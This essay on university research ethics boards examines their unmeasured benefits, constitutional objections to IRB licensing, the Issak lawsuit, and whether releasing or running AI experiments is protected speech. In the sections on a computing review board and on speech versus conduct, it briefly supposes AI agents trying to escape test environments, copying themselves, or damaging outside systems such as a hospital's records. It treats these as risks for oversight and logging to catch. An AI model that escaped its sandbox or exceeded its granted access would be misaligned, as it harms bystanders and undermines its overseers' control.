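In a hypothetical case where a treatment prevents 1,200 deaths a year and review delayed the trial by three months, the estimate is 300 deaths from the delay. For a treatment of a common disease such as heart attack, even a short delay produces an estimate easily larger than the number of subjects a board could plausibly have saved in that trial.

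The calculation assumes that review held the trial up, which is false if the researchers were also waiting for money or contracts. It also assumes that if the result came earlier, doctors would adopt the treatment earlier by the same amount. And the method starts from trials that succeeded. Most proposed treatments don't save thousands of lives, and some do harm, so one can't multiply the figure for a famous success by the number of trials that boards review. A fair estimate would average over all the delayed trials, including those in which the delay didn't harm patients. It would also need to include how much protection would be lost with faster review.

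Even with these corrections, the method shows that delay can kill people whom the board will never hear about. This matters because boards tend to treat waiting as the safe choice. In social research, the harms of review are harder to count. An opinion article in Times Higher Education, *Social research is being stymied by excessive ethical oversight*, argues that timeliness can matter there as much as in medicine, and that cautious committees also distort research by ruling out particular methods. Counting days of delay would miss this distortion, since a study that drops its best method may still start on schedule.

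### Measuring harm that did not happen

The benefits of review are even less well documented. GAO found in 2023 that neither of the two federal agencies overseeing IRBs had assessed how well boards protect human subjects. The agencies inspect boards for compliance with the regulations, but they inspect few of them. The Office for Human Research Protections, which is responsible for HHS-supported research, averaged seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, covering fewer than 1 percent of the boards it oversees. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections a year.

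HHS's inspector general recommended work on performance measures in 1998, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. When agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of adverse events, meaning medical problems that subjects suffer during a study. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the numbers would be valid. The government doesn't have a reliable count of the protocols that boards review. One organization with eight boards reported the combined total of protocols for each one.

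Some of the reasons for this ignorance are legitimate. Boards, sponsors, universities and investigators all protect subjects, so it is hard to tell which of them prevented an injury. Serious injuries are also rare. Suppose that one study in a thousand would seriously injure someone without review, and one in two thousand with it. Researchers would need about 47,000 reviewed studies and 47,000 unreviewed ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. About 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting subjects in the United States in October 2022, according to GAO, and almost nobody would agree to leave half of them unreviewed.

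The lack of evidence that boards protect people therefore doesn't show that they fail to. Showing that would take a study that could detect a benefit but found none, and no one has done one. Deterrence makes any benefit harder to detect, because a researcher who expects the board to refuse a dangerous plan may drop it or make it safer before applying. The board's files would then contain at most the safer plan, approved after trivial edits, and the review would look useless. The files also omit valuable studies that researchers abandoned because they expected months of argument. Critics and defenders of review can both point to studies that never took place, but neither can count them.

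When a study could kill someone, it is still reasonable to keep a check whose benefit nobody has measured, because it is clear how the check might work. This argument, like the case for cautious boards, weakens as the possible harm becomes milder.

Researchers have proposed indirect measures. GAO lists audits of board meetings by members of other boards, surveys of researchers and participants, and mock protocols with known ethical problems. Mock protocols seem the most useful, because they reveal both kinds of error. An evaluator can hide a danger in a protocol and see whether the board finds it, or submit a harmless study on an unpopular topic and see whether the board obstructs it. But these tests of judgment can't show how many injuries a board prevents. None of these measures is yet widely used or studied. HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to bring experts together on the problem, and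 in 2018 researchers formed a consortium to develop measures of quality, work that Penn Medicine's *The Problem* calls "long overdue".

### What carries over to a new board

Members of a board for hazardous computational experiments would have their own opinions about AI, so the bias found in 1985 could affect their decisions too. They might refuse a study because its findings could embarrass a company or help the side they oppose in a policy dispute. The risk should be smaller if the board has to answer a factual question, such as whether the agent under test can reach machines outside the laboratory. Asking whether the research is good for society would encourage the kind of judgment that Ceci and his colleagues found. But nobody has tested how much narrower questions reduce bias.

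The experiment by Levari and colleagues applies most directly to a board that reviewed every computing project on campus. Nearly all of its cases would be harmless, so its members might begin to see danger in ordinary ones. A board that reviewed only a short list of dangerous experiments would avoid those conditions but could face the reverse problem. When the researchers made blue dots more common, participants became less willing to call a dot blue. By analogy, reviewers who see serious hazards every week might start to approve moderate ones with too little scrutiny.

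Boards that review AI experiments would probably be inconsistent too, and might be more so at first, since a new board has no past decisions to compare with. The figures on the burden of review are less useful. Much of the work that Green and colleagues recorded went into consent forms, which bystanders at risk from an escaped program don't sign. Whitney and Schneider's calculation applies only where an experiment's result would save lives at a rate someone can estimate, which is seldom true of a test of an AI agent.

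A computing board could measure its results better than an IRB can. An agent's attempts to leave its test environment can be logged even when they hurt no one, and such near misses should be much more common than injuries. If they occurred in one experiment in twenty and review halved the rate, about 900 experiments in each group would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 47,000. The university would have to start keeping these records before it created the board, to have a baseline. Logs wouldn't capture experiments that researchers gave up or redesigned before applying, so someone would have to ask the researchers about those, preferably in confidence and through an office that has no say over their next application.

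## Is a permission requirement for research a form of censorship?

A university could correct a biased or inconsistent board by training its members, narrowing their questions and testing them with mock protocols. These remedies wouldn't satisfy Philip Hamburger, whose objection applies even to a board that makes no mistakes. He thinks scholars should not need a board's permission to speak or publish in the first place. His argument concerns the US Constitution, and it has four steps:

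1. The First Amendment forbids the government to license speech or the press.
2. The Common Rule requires approval for "research", which it defines partly by the aim of contributing to generalizable knowledge. Scholars express such knowledge in statements, so the rule picks out research by what a scholar hopes to say.
3. IRB approval is therefore a license to speak and publish.
4. The government can't cure this defect by working through grant conditions and university boards instead of direct commands.

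Hamburger compares IRB review to the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England under the Star Chamber, a royal court. The English government delegated some of that licensing to senior clergy, judges and university officials, and relied on the printers' own association for some of the enforcement. So the presence of professors on IRBs doesn't reassure him.

His analysis leaves out the Food and Drug Administration's separate requirement for IRB review. He accepts that governments may license conduct and products, so his argument works only if IRBs control speech, not just conduct that happens to involve some talking.

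### Does the Common Rule regulate speech?

The law professor Richard Epstein, who also wanted to curb institutional review boards (IRBs), doubted that requiring their permission for research is censorship. He thought the regulations aimed at health and safety and affected speech only incidentally. Hamburger (2007), in *"Ingenious Arguments" or a Serious Constitutional Problem?*, disagreed, citing the government's own wording. The government asks universities to acknowledge that generalizable knowledge is knowledge "expressed" in theories, principles and statements of relationships. Boards and government committees also commonly take "research" to mean work that the investigator plans to publish.

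The University of Tennessee's *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a court filing defending its IRB, answers part of the censorship objection well. It points out that a student using data that someone else has already collected and stripped of names can fill a dissertation with general conclusions without going to the IRB. If approval were a license to publish generalizable knowledge, this student would need it too, so it is better described as a license to collect information from or about people.

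Hamburger can still reply to that description that collecting information by interviewing people is speech, and that a scholar who can't collect information may have nothing to publish. *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws* (Chen, 2015) relies on the second point and compares research with journalism. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court said that freedom of the press would mean little without some protection for gathering news.

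How much protection research gets depends on why the government is regulating it. When a law regulates ordinary conduct, American courts ask only whether it is a reasonable means to a legitimate aim. When a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content, they apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires an important public interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. When a law singles out speech for its content, they apply "strict scrutiny", under which the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

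John Robertson, a law professor, defended IRBs in articles between 1977 and 1982, long before Hamburger attacked them. Chen counts him among the scholars who think the Constitution protects the conduct of research because publication depends on it. According to Hamburger, Robertson called this a "negative" right, which stops the government from interfering with a scholar but offers only limited protection against conditions on money that the government didn't have to give. So Robertson and Hamburger agree that research has constitutional protection but disagree about whether that protection rules out IRBs. Chen also discusses James Weinstein, who defended IRBs in 2007 by arguing that review burdens speech only incidentally, because the regulations don't target the expressive part of research.

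Weinstein seems clearly right about drug trials. A board worried about liver damage is not thinking about what the eventual article will say. Hamburger answers that in practice boards protect people mostly by controlling words, since they make researchers change their questionnaires, consent forms and even publications. He estimates that this happens at least 100,000 times a year. The figure is rough, based partly on conversations with board members, and it counts very different interventions together. Telling a sociologist not to ask about race is much closer to the kind of censorship that worried the First Amendment's drafters than telling a surgeon to mention the risk of infection on a consent form, which hardly qualifies.

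### Why is permission worse than later punishment?

American courts allow some speech to be penalized after publication, for example through libel damages, but would almost never let an official block it in advance. One reason is that after publication a jury can consider what the speaker actually said and what harm it did, while a censor has to guess. Prior restraint is also easier for officials, who can stop a publication by refusing permission or not answering, without having to bring and prove a case as a prosecutor must. And people who need a permit tend to ask only for what they expect to get. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court said that unlimited discretion over permits intimidates speakers into censoring themselves, even if officials never abuse it.

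Hamburger describes IRB review as licensing and denies that he is making an ordinary prior-restraint argument. He thinks prior restraint is too broad a category for his purpose because it also includes court injunctions. An injunction stops a particular speaker after a judge has considered the case, whereas a licensing system makes everyone ask permission, including the great majority whose speech would harm nobody. He argues that the Supreme Court's decisions have made IRBs look legitimate and that the Court should reconsider them, and he doesn't claim that current doctrine supports him.

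Some defenders of IRBs find this language exaggerated. Robert Levine, who wrote a standard book on research ethics, pointed out that the First Amendment doesn't forbid every prior restraint. The preference for punishing speech afterwards rather than blocking it in advance assumes that society can survive the harm and then deal with it. This is usually true of an insulting pamphlet or an upsetting questionnaire, but less true when the first mistake could kill people. The Supreme Court struck down a prior restraint on a newspaper in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), but it also said the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

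The Court has demanded strict procedures where it has allowed licensing of speech. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without doing so. The state prosecuted him, even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Court overturned his conviction because the system had too few safeguards. It held that the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The censor has a short, fixed period in which to either license the film or go to court to stop it, and the court must then decide promptly.

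IRBs would fail each part of this test. The Common Rule sets no deadline for a board's first decision. A board may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every criterion, so in practice the researcher has to persuade the board. Chen quotes an article in a research-ethics journal that makes the same point and adds that the board need not find a flaw before it refuses. The rule also doesn't require a board to go to court, and researchers who have sued have had little success. In *Halikas v. University of Minnesota* (1996), a federal district court ruled for the university and its IRB and said there is no "substantive due process right to conduct human-subject research". That case concerned due process, so it doesn't settle the free-speech question, but Chen thinks that under its reasoning most investigators could complain only about procedure.

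*Freedman*, however, probably doesn't apply to all IRB decisions. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in public parks didn't need *Freedman*'s procedures, because officials weren't judging what anyone would say. The permit system still needed adequate standards for officials to follow and effective review by a court. IRBs resemble the park officials if they judge only physical danger, but they are more like Maryland's censors if they also judge whether a question is worth asking.

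### Grants, lawsuits and private universities

The Constitution limits what the government may demand in return for a grant, so the AAUP staff's funding argument of 2001 doesn't justify every condition. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not refuse someone a benefit on a basis that infringes a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. The Supreme Court also said in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) that the government has less room to control speech in universities through funding conditions, because free expression is so important there.

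However, *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) held that a funding condition is valid if Congress could have imposed the same requirement directly. So if the government could lawfully require IRB approval for everyone, the funding argument is unnecessary. If it couldn't, the AAUP has to show that paying for a study gives the government additional power. That is plausible for power over the study itself, but much less so for power over a colleague's unfunded interviews.

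For unfunded work, the AAUP staff relied on the scholar's duty not to harm subjects. Hamburger replied that we can infer almost nothing about how the government may enforce a duty from the fact that the duty exists. Newspapers have a duty not to defame people, for example, but no state may require editors to submit their stories for approval. This reply defeats the AAUP staff's argument as stated, but only where the research is like a newspaper story. Pharmaceutical companies have a duty not to poison people, and the government does require them to get approval in advance.

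Hamburger also holds the government responsible for universities' fear of lawsuits, which keeps much unfunded research under review. He argues that by tying IRBs to grants for decades, the government made them the standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect in negligence cases. He therefore regards state negligence law as the most far-reaching pressure on universities, and as government action that the First Amendment should restrain.

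If Hamburger is right about negligence law, relying on liability alone could bring prior review back, unless courts also make clear that a university need not review harmless studies. A university that expects to pay for its researchers' mistakes has good reason to inspect their plans beforehand. This is a problem for critics who want lawsuits to replace review, such as Russell Warne, a former psychology professor, who says in The College Fix's *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to 'cultural appropriateness'* (2026) that civil lawsuits and criminal charges already deal with harm from social research.

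Private universities are a further difficulty for Chen, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. A private university can generally make its own rules about what its professors say in their work. Chen argues that IRBs at these universities should still count as state actors, because federal rules determine their composition and duties, and university officials can't approve a study that the board has refused. In *Missert v. Trustees of Boston University* (1999), a federal district court remarked that an IRB's decision "may well constitute state action", but it didn't have to decide the point. The argument is strongest for federally funded studies, which can't begin without the board's approval, and weak for an unfunded study at a private university that chose to review everything.

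The government's role is easier to see in a few states. Chen notes that New York, Virginia and Maryland have statutes that require review of much human research, no matter who funds or conducts it. Breaking Virginia's law is a misdemeanor. Because these laws bind private researchers directly, Hamburger wouldn't need his argument about grants in these states. He would still have to show that the laws regulate speech, which is harder in New York because its statute covers only research that involves physical or psychological intervention on the subject's body.

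### Could narrower rules cure the defect?

Chen, a law professor in Taiwan, takes a position between Hamburger and the defenders of IRBs. Chen argues that prior review of research can be constitutional, but that the Common Rule gives boards so much discretion that it amounts to a content-based prior restraint, meaning one that lets officials judge what people want to say.

A permission requirement for research can be compared to a parade permit, since both research and parades can affect people who have no part in them. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement because officials could consider only the time, place and manner of the parade. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), it rejected a system that let officials decide which views people could express in the streets. Chen thinks the Common Rule resembles the Louisiana system. Its criteria are abstract, such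 as whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits. Boards must check these criteria but aren't limited to them, so a board that dislikes a researcher's views can refuse a study without breaking any rule. The experiment by Ceci and his colleagues suggests that this danger was real.

Chen would keep review, because researchers have too much interest in finishing their studies to be trusted as the only judges of risk, but would limit what boards may consider. Boards could protect people's lives, health, liberty, privacy and property, mainly by regulating the time, place and manner of a study. They could correct false or misleading consent forms, because a person who has been deceived hasn't really agreed to the risk. They could restrict the content of speech only where the law already gives it little or no protection, as with threats of violence. Chen would also let researchers appeal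 a board's decision. In Denmark and Norway, a researcher who loses before a regional committee can take the case to a national one.

With these limits in place, Chen would extend mandatory review to research without federal funding, because the source of a study's funding does not affect how dangerous it is. The reform would narrow each board's powers but might bring more studies before boards. Hamburger would presumably object, since a scholar who only wanted to talk to people would still need permission.

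Chen's test is easy to apply to bodily injury but much harder to apply to distress. Suppose a board forbids a question about sexual abuse because it might upset people. The question upsets them because of what it means, and in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) the Supreme Court held that listeners' reactions to speech aren't a content-neutral reason for regulating it. Chen lists health among the interests a board may protect but doesn't explain how a board could protect it when the words themselves cause the harm. The problem hardly arises for bystanders whose computers or medical records an experiment might damage, because the damage doesn't depend on anyone understanding a message. Chen explicitly allows boards to protect third parties from such side effects.

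### *Issak v. University of Tennessee*

A case now before a federal court in Tennessee could test much of this argument. Idil Issak, a doctoral student in anthropology at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, sued in June 2025. Her lawyers work for the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a litigation group that Hamburger founded. The group's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) gives her account, which has not yet been tested at trial.

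Issak wants to interview Ethiopian women who work as domestic servants in the United Arab Emirates. She alleges that her doctoral committee approved the project in November 2023 and that she first applied to the IRB in February 2024. According to the complaint, the board insisted on approval from an ethics committee in the Emirates, citing a health department standard that applied only in Abu Dhabi, where she didn't plan to work. It also wanted a memo on the project's cultural appropriateness. In August 2024 a board official wrote that her application didn't yet show that the project was human-subjects research. He told her to revise the application rather than telling her she was free to begin.

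Issak says that by August 2025 she had amended and resubmitted her application more than six times without approval. The board turned down one version because her adviser hadn't signed off on it. She alleges that this adviser had earlier told her to choose between a lawsuit and her doctorate, and she has since found new advisers. She had replaced "exploitation" with "working conditions" in her title. She says her latest application covers only a quarter of what she meant to study. The university answers that the later review can't have caused the cut, because she had already reported "only doing 25 percent" in May 2024. This doesn't fully clear the board, because by then it had already had her application for more than two months.

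Her claim is much narrower than Hamburger's theory. She challenges the approval requirement only for social science that consists entirely of communication, not for medical or federally funded research. The court therefore doesn't have to decide whether the government may make review a condition of its grants. Because the university is public, she also avoids most of the difficulty about private boards.

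The university's main defence is that review regulates conduct. It argues that the risks and purpose of a planned investigation trigger review, whatever ends up in the dissertation, and that an interview isn't protected speech merely because it uses words. The second claim is hard to accept, since asking people about their working lives is an ordinary example of speech. The purpose test also has a familiar oddity. Under the oral history exclusion, Issak could ask the same women the same questions without approval if she were writing about them as individuals. The university defends the distinction by saying that systematic research can endanger whole groups, and that historians and journalists have their own ethical codes. But it also accepts that historians and journalists may deliberately expose people to public scrutiny or even harm, which means that an interview exposing a named servant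 might not need the permission required for a confidential one.

The university has a stronger argument when it says that Issak would be acting in its name. Students already accept a lot of prior review, and Issak doesn't object that her doctoral committee had to approve her proposal before she could write a dissertation. A university can reasonably supervise the work for which it awards a degree. This argument is much weaker for a tenured professor, whose research isn't part of anyone's instruction. Even for a student, it supports supervision by people who understand the project. Issak alleges that the board members who reviewed her application knew nothing about the relevant Emirati laws. The university replies that the board can consult an anthropologist.

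The research also poses a real danger to the women. Under the *kafala* system, migrant workers in the Emirates depend on their employers for the right to enter and remain in the country. The university says that Issak planned to study how the women resist their employers, which could put them at great risk if an employer found out. The James G. Martin Center's *A Little-Known Lawsuit May Weaken University Ethics Boards* (2026), an opinion article by Warne in support of Issak, goes too far in saying it isn't clear how her research could harm anyone. A board could reasonably ask how she will keep her recordings secret and where the interviews will take place. These questions have little to do with whether a title should mention exploitation.

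The university denies that its board has unlimited discretion or that review forces Issak to give up any right in exchange for her doctorate. It argues that even if the court applies a stricter test, the university need not prove with data that review works, because history, consensus and common sense are enough. As evidence of consensus, it cites the 17 federal agencies that have adopted the system. Her lawyers say in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Plaintiff's Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that it is too early for the court to decide whether review could survive intermediate or strict scrutiny. The court might also avoid the constitutional question, because the university claims that the IRB shares the state's immunity from lawsuits, that Issak sued too late, and that she lacks standing for some of her complaints.

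The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026 strengthens Issak's case on one important point. A therapist who worked only by talking to clients had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, meaning attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held, eight to one, that the law regulated her speech and not merely her conduct. Margot Cleveland, Issak's lead lawyer, told the James G. Martin Center that under this decision, what a government calls its rule doesn't matter if the rule in fact regulates speech. She concludes that the IRB requirement must face strict scrutiny and will fail it, because the university would let a journalist or historian ask the same questions.

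After *Chiles*, it is harder to defend review by arguing that an interview is conduct rather than speech. The decision helps Issak less with the rest of her case. Colorado had banned one kind of counselling while allowing counselling that supported a client's identity, whereas the Common Rule doesn't favor either side of any debate. The therapist was also challenging a ban, not a requirement to ask permission. She already held a state license, and her case didn't question whether Colorado could require one. In an unrelated free-speech case, the Tennessee Attorney General's office, which is defending the university, has denied that *Chiles* resolves that dispute (*Defendants' Response to Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2026). The office declined to comment to the James G. Martin Center on Issak's case.

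The College Fix reports that the trial is set for May 2027. No ruling on the university's motion to dismiss appears to have become public by early October 2026. Even if the schedule holds, the trial will come more than three years after Issak's first application, and an appeal could take much longer. Students in her program normally have to finish within eight years, and she was entering her eighth in August 2025. *Freedman* required prompt judicial decisions because a long enough delay can have the same effect as a refusal.

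If Issak wins, researchers at public universities might no longer need approval for studies that consist only of conversation. Medical trials would still need it, as would psychology experiments that measure heart rates or give people electric shocks. The ruling would help a scientist who wants to release an AI agent onto a live network only if a court treated running the software as speech.

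## Is running an AI experiment speech or conduct?

A computer program is both text that people can read and instructions that a machine can carry out. AI researchers may write, publish and run the same file, and the First Amendment may protect some of these acts but not others. Hamburger's objection to licensing is strongest against a board that controls interviews. How far the objection applies to AI research depends on whether a rule controls writing, publishing or running a program.

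Suppose a university group invents a method by which an AI model improves itself. The model writes practice problems, grades its own answers and retrains on the best ones. The group might do any of four things:

- Case A: publish a paper that describes the method.
- Case B: release the code, or the weights of a model trained with it. (Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves.)
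- Case C: run the method on an isolated machine with no connection to anything outside the laboratory.
- Case D: run it as an agent with access to live outside systems, so that the model can, for example, rent servers or log in to websites while it tries to improve.

### Three views of experiments

McDonald (2005), in *Government Regulation or Other "Abridgements" of Scientific Research*, argues that experiments are generally conduct, because the First Amendment doesn't mention science and a scientist who carries out a typical laboratory procedure is neither speaking nor printing. After reviewing Supreme Court decisions and American political tradition, he finds that Americans have respected free inquiry for much of the past century, but that this tradition isn't rooted deeply enough to justify a special constitutional right. He concludes that there is no First Amendment right to do research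 as such.

This still leaves scientists with a good deal of protection, because McDonald separates the parts of research that communicate something from the parts that don't, and counts publishing results, receiving information from a willing source, and even writing down one's own observations as communication. A law that restricts an experiment for reasons unrelated to expression may also need a court's scrutiny in some cases if it burdens scientific expression. Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, likewise favors limited protection. Keane also describes how voters can create a right that the First Amendment may not contain, as Californians did in 2004 when they added a right to conduct stem cell research to their state constitution.

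Favre and McKinnon (1981), in *The New Prometheus*, defend a much broader right. They think the First Amendment can protect scientific inquiry as speech or as a necessary incident to speech, and they suggest that inquiry might also be a separate fundamental right, like privacy or the freedom to travel. Robertson had already argued that the Constitution protects research because publication depends on it.

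Other defenders of research compare an experiment to burning a flag in protest. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct counts as expression if the person intends to convey a particular message and viewers are very likely to understand it.

Ram (2017), in *Science as Speech*, wants to protect research but rejects both of these arguments. She points out that an experiment seeks information rather than conveying it, and that often only the research materials are there to receive a message. The Supreme Court also said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* that conduct isn't inherently expressive if people need an explanation in words to see its point, and nearly every experiment needs one. Ram thinks expressive conduct requires two conscious communicators, so even though a researcher can direct an AI agent in plain English and get a sensible reply, a court would have to find that the agent was conscious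 before it could count as the audience.

Ram's main objection to the precursor argument is that it has no clear limit, since people could claim constitutional protection for baking a cake if they meant to write about it afterwards. The argument also relies on an analogy with newsgathering, and the right to gather news is uncertain. In *Branzburg*, the Supreme Court spoke favorably of newsgathering but refused to let reporters withhold confidential sources from grand juries, and it said that reporters who steal documents or tap telephones are as liable as anyone else. Robertson tried to limit the argument by saying that science and the press are especially useful to public decisions. Ram replies that judges would then have to rank kinds of protected speech by their worth, which the Court has generally refused to do.

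Ram argues instead that the First Amendment should protect the production of knowledge. The freedom to debate gun laws would be worth much less if a government could forbid the research that might show whether those laws save lives. She adapts her test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a man who had burned his draft card in protest. On her version, a law that restricts experiments is valid if:

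1. the government has the constitutional power to pass it;
2. it furthers an important or substantial government interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to suppressing the production of knowledge; and
4. it restricts First Amendment freedoms no more than is essential to that interest.

The third condition matters most. Ram thinks a ban on editing the genes of human embryos in the laboratory would fail if its purpose were to keep doctors from later using the technique, because laboratory work brings that use closer only by producing knowledge. A ban on cloning human embryos for research would probably pass if its purpose were to protect the women who supply the eggs, because the research itself harms them.

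The cloning example also shows how easily a legislature could evade the test. Ram accepts a complete ban, even though requiring free and informed consent would stop much less research, because courts apply the fourth condition loosely once the purpose is legitimate. Legislators could therefore ban cloning merely because they disliked it, by citing concern for the women. Ram admits that identifying a law's purpose is not straightforward, but notes that courts have to do it elsewhere. She adds that closing off an entire field might be unconstitutional whatever the purpose. Her test is a proposal to courts rather than settled law.

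### What the encryption cases decided

The best-known American decisions on whether software is speech concern encryption. The US government had earlier tried to review cryptographers' papers before publication, and in the 1990s it restricted the export of encryption software because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide their messages. Daniel Bernstein, while a doctoral student at Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a paper, as source code (the text that programmers write and read) and as a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for all three. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that the paper did not need a license.

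The Commerce Department took over export controls on encryption in 1996. Its rules let anyone export source code printed on paper, but required a license to export the same code on a floppy disk or post it online where foreigners could read it.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that a computer can't use source code until someone translates it into object code, the machine-readable form, and that a text doesn't lose its protection merely because it is also useful. If it did, the majority said, the government could start licensing speech once computers could obey spoken commands. That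 example is more pressing now that people direct AI agents by talking to them.

The majority then applied *Freedman* and held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because they set no deadline once officials had referred an application to the President and didn't allow a court to review a refusal. All three judges agreed that the government's purpose didn't affect this part of the analysis. A purpose test like Ram's may therefore suit a rule about experiments, but it can't justify a licensing system that applies directly to expression.

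The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. It said that much software surely isn't expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. The Snuffle code couldn't encrypt anything until someone added a missing part, which made it easier to see as an explanation than as a tool. Judge T. G. Nelson dissented because he thought encryption code was mainly a tool for controlling computers. He wrote that most people who obtained it wanted to protect their messages, not to discuss the code. But he would have let Bernstein argue separately that the rules violated his own rights as a scholar.

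Less than five months after the decision, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), the rehearing never happened. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, explains that the government changed its rules first, and the appeals court sent the case back to the district court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the looser rules were still too burdensome. In October 2002 a government lawyer told the court that officials wouldn't enforce several of them, and in July 2003 the judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, announced that the case was over "for now." A withdrawn opinion isn't binding precedent, so Bernstein's victory is useful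 mainly as a source of legal arguments.

Peter Junger's case produced a more durable ruling. Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a license. A trial judge held that the code wasn't expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it. The AAUP joined a brief in support of his appeal, arguing that source code is protected expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed and reversed the decision.

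But the court didn't strike down the export rules. It held that a program's practical power matters later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are real and not merely conjectural, and that its rule will directly reduce them. The court accepted that national security could outweigh Junger's interest in publishing, and returned the case to the trial judge to consider the amended rules. The Sixth Circuit didn't withdraw this opinion, and other courts, including the one in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, have since cited it on the point that source code is expressive.

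Both professors' cases concerned publication. The export rules didn't stop Bernstein from encrypting his own files or Junger from running his programs in class, so neither court had to decide whether running software is speech. An earlier ruling in Bernstein's case had listed recipes among the instructions that count as speech. Following a recipe is a different act from publishing one, as Ram's cake example suggests. A court could apply *Junger* in full to a researcher who posts an agent's source code and still treat running the agent as conduct.

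### Are model weights speech?

Neither decision covers model weights, and the current argument about them starts from how they differ from source code. People write source code for other people as well as for machines. Weights are set by a training process, and even an expert can't tell what a model will do just by reading them. In this respect they resemble object code, on which the Ninth Circuit panel gave no opinion. Judge Nelson's point about encryption also seems to apply, since most people who download a model want to use it and aren't interested in the numbers.

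Still, weights could count as speech even though people can't read them. Ram reports that another federal appeals court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that the First Amendment protects object code, which can also carry messages between programmers. The Sixth Circuit observed that most of the public can't read a musical score either. Some researchers examine weights to find out how a model works, and releasing them lets others check a group's claims more thoroughly than a paper alone would.

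A court might decide the question on evidence about how scientists use weights. Bernstein submitted statements from cryptographers about their use of source code, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. A scholar who released a small model built to test a hypothesis could probably make a similar showing. A company releasing a general-purpose product would find that harder, although the files might look much the same.

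The answer matters most if the government wants to require a license for releasing weights. If weights are speech, the licensing system would probably need the deadlines and court review that *Freedman* requires; otherwise, an ordinary permit might be enough. The answer matters less for a simple restriction backed by good evidence, because under *Junger* the government can limit even protected code when it proves a serious harm. The government would have a better chance of defending a rule covering models that can break into computers than one covering models that argue for unwelcome opinions.

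### The views applied to the four cases

The table shows roughly where each view leads. The middle column includes Robertson's limit on his own argument, that a scientist "may not cause direct, substantial harm to the cognizable interests of others." Even this broad right to research does not include a right to endanger bystanders.

| Case | Experiments are conduct (McDonald) | Experiments are a precursor to speech (Robertson; Favre and McKinnon) | Experiments produce knowledge (Ram) |
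|---|---|---|---|
| A. Publishing the paper | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| B. Releasing code or weights | Source code protected; weights uncertain | Source code protected; weights uncertain | Source code protected; for weights, much depends on whether the rule targets knowledge or use |
| C. Running it on an isolated machine | Open to regulation, with some scrutiny if the rule burdens expression | Protected unless it directly endangers others | Protected from bans aimed at the findings; safety rules allowed |
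| D. Running it with access to live systems | Open to regulation | Open to regulation where it directly endangers others | Open to regulation aimed at harm from the run |

Case A is easy to decide on any view, even when the method is dangerous. The Ninth Circuit panel noted that to block a publication on national security grounds, the government would have to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." A paper on self-improving models would rarely meet that standard, since a reader would still need skill, time and computers to use it.

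In Case B, releasing a program is sometimes the same act as running it. Posting source code leaves others to decide whether to use it, but someone who sends out a self-copying program decides for every machine it reaches. Calling that release a publication shouldn't change how a court treats the damage. Many releases fall in between, such as an agent that starts working as soon as a user installs it. The more decisions other people must make before any harm occurs, the more the release resembles publishing a text.

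The views differ most on Case C. An isolated machine doesn't endanger outsiders if the isolation works, so a government that bans the experiment anyway probably fears what the researchers will learn. Under Ram's test, that ban would presumably be invalid. For McDonald, running the method is still conduct, and the researchers would have to show that the ban burdened their expression. This is a gap in his position, because a government could keep an unwelcome fact out of public debate by stopping the experiment before anyone had a result to publish. The professional account of academic freedom fills part of the gap inside universities, because it covers a scholar's choice of methods whether or not the Constitution treats them as speech.

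Under all three views, the government may act in Case D, because an agent that damages a hospital's records does the same harm whether or not anyone writes it up. A permit requirement for such experiments could resemble a building permit. The Ninth Circuit panel gave building permits as an example of a general law that carries little danger of censorship, even though an official could misuse the permit requirement against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. But the comparison works only if the rule applies to anyone who gives an agent this kind of access. A rule that covered scholars seeking generalizable knowledge but exempted a company doing the same thing for profit would again be open to Hamburger's objection.

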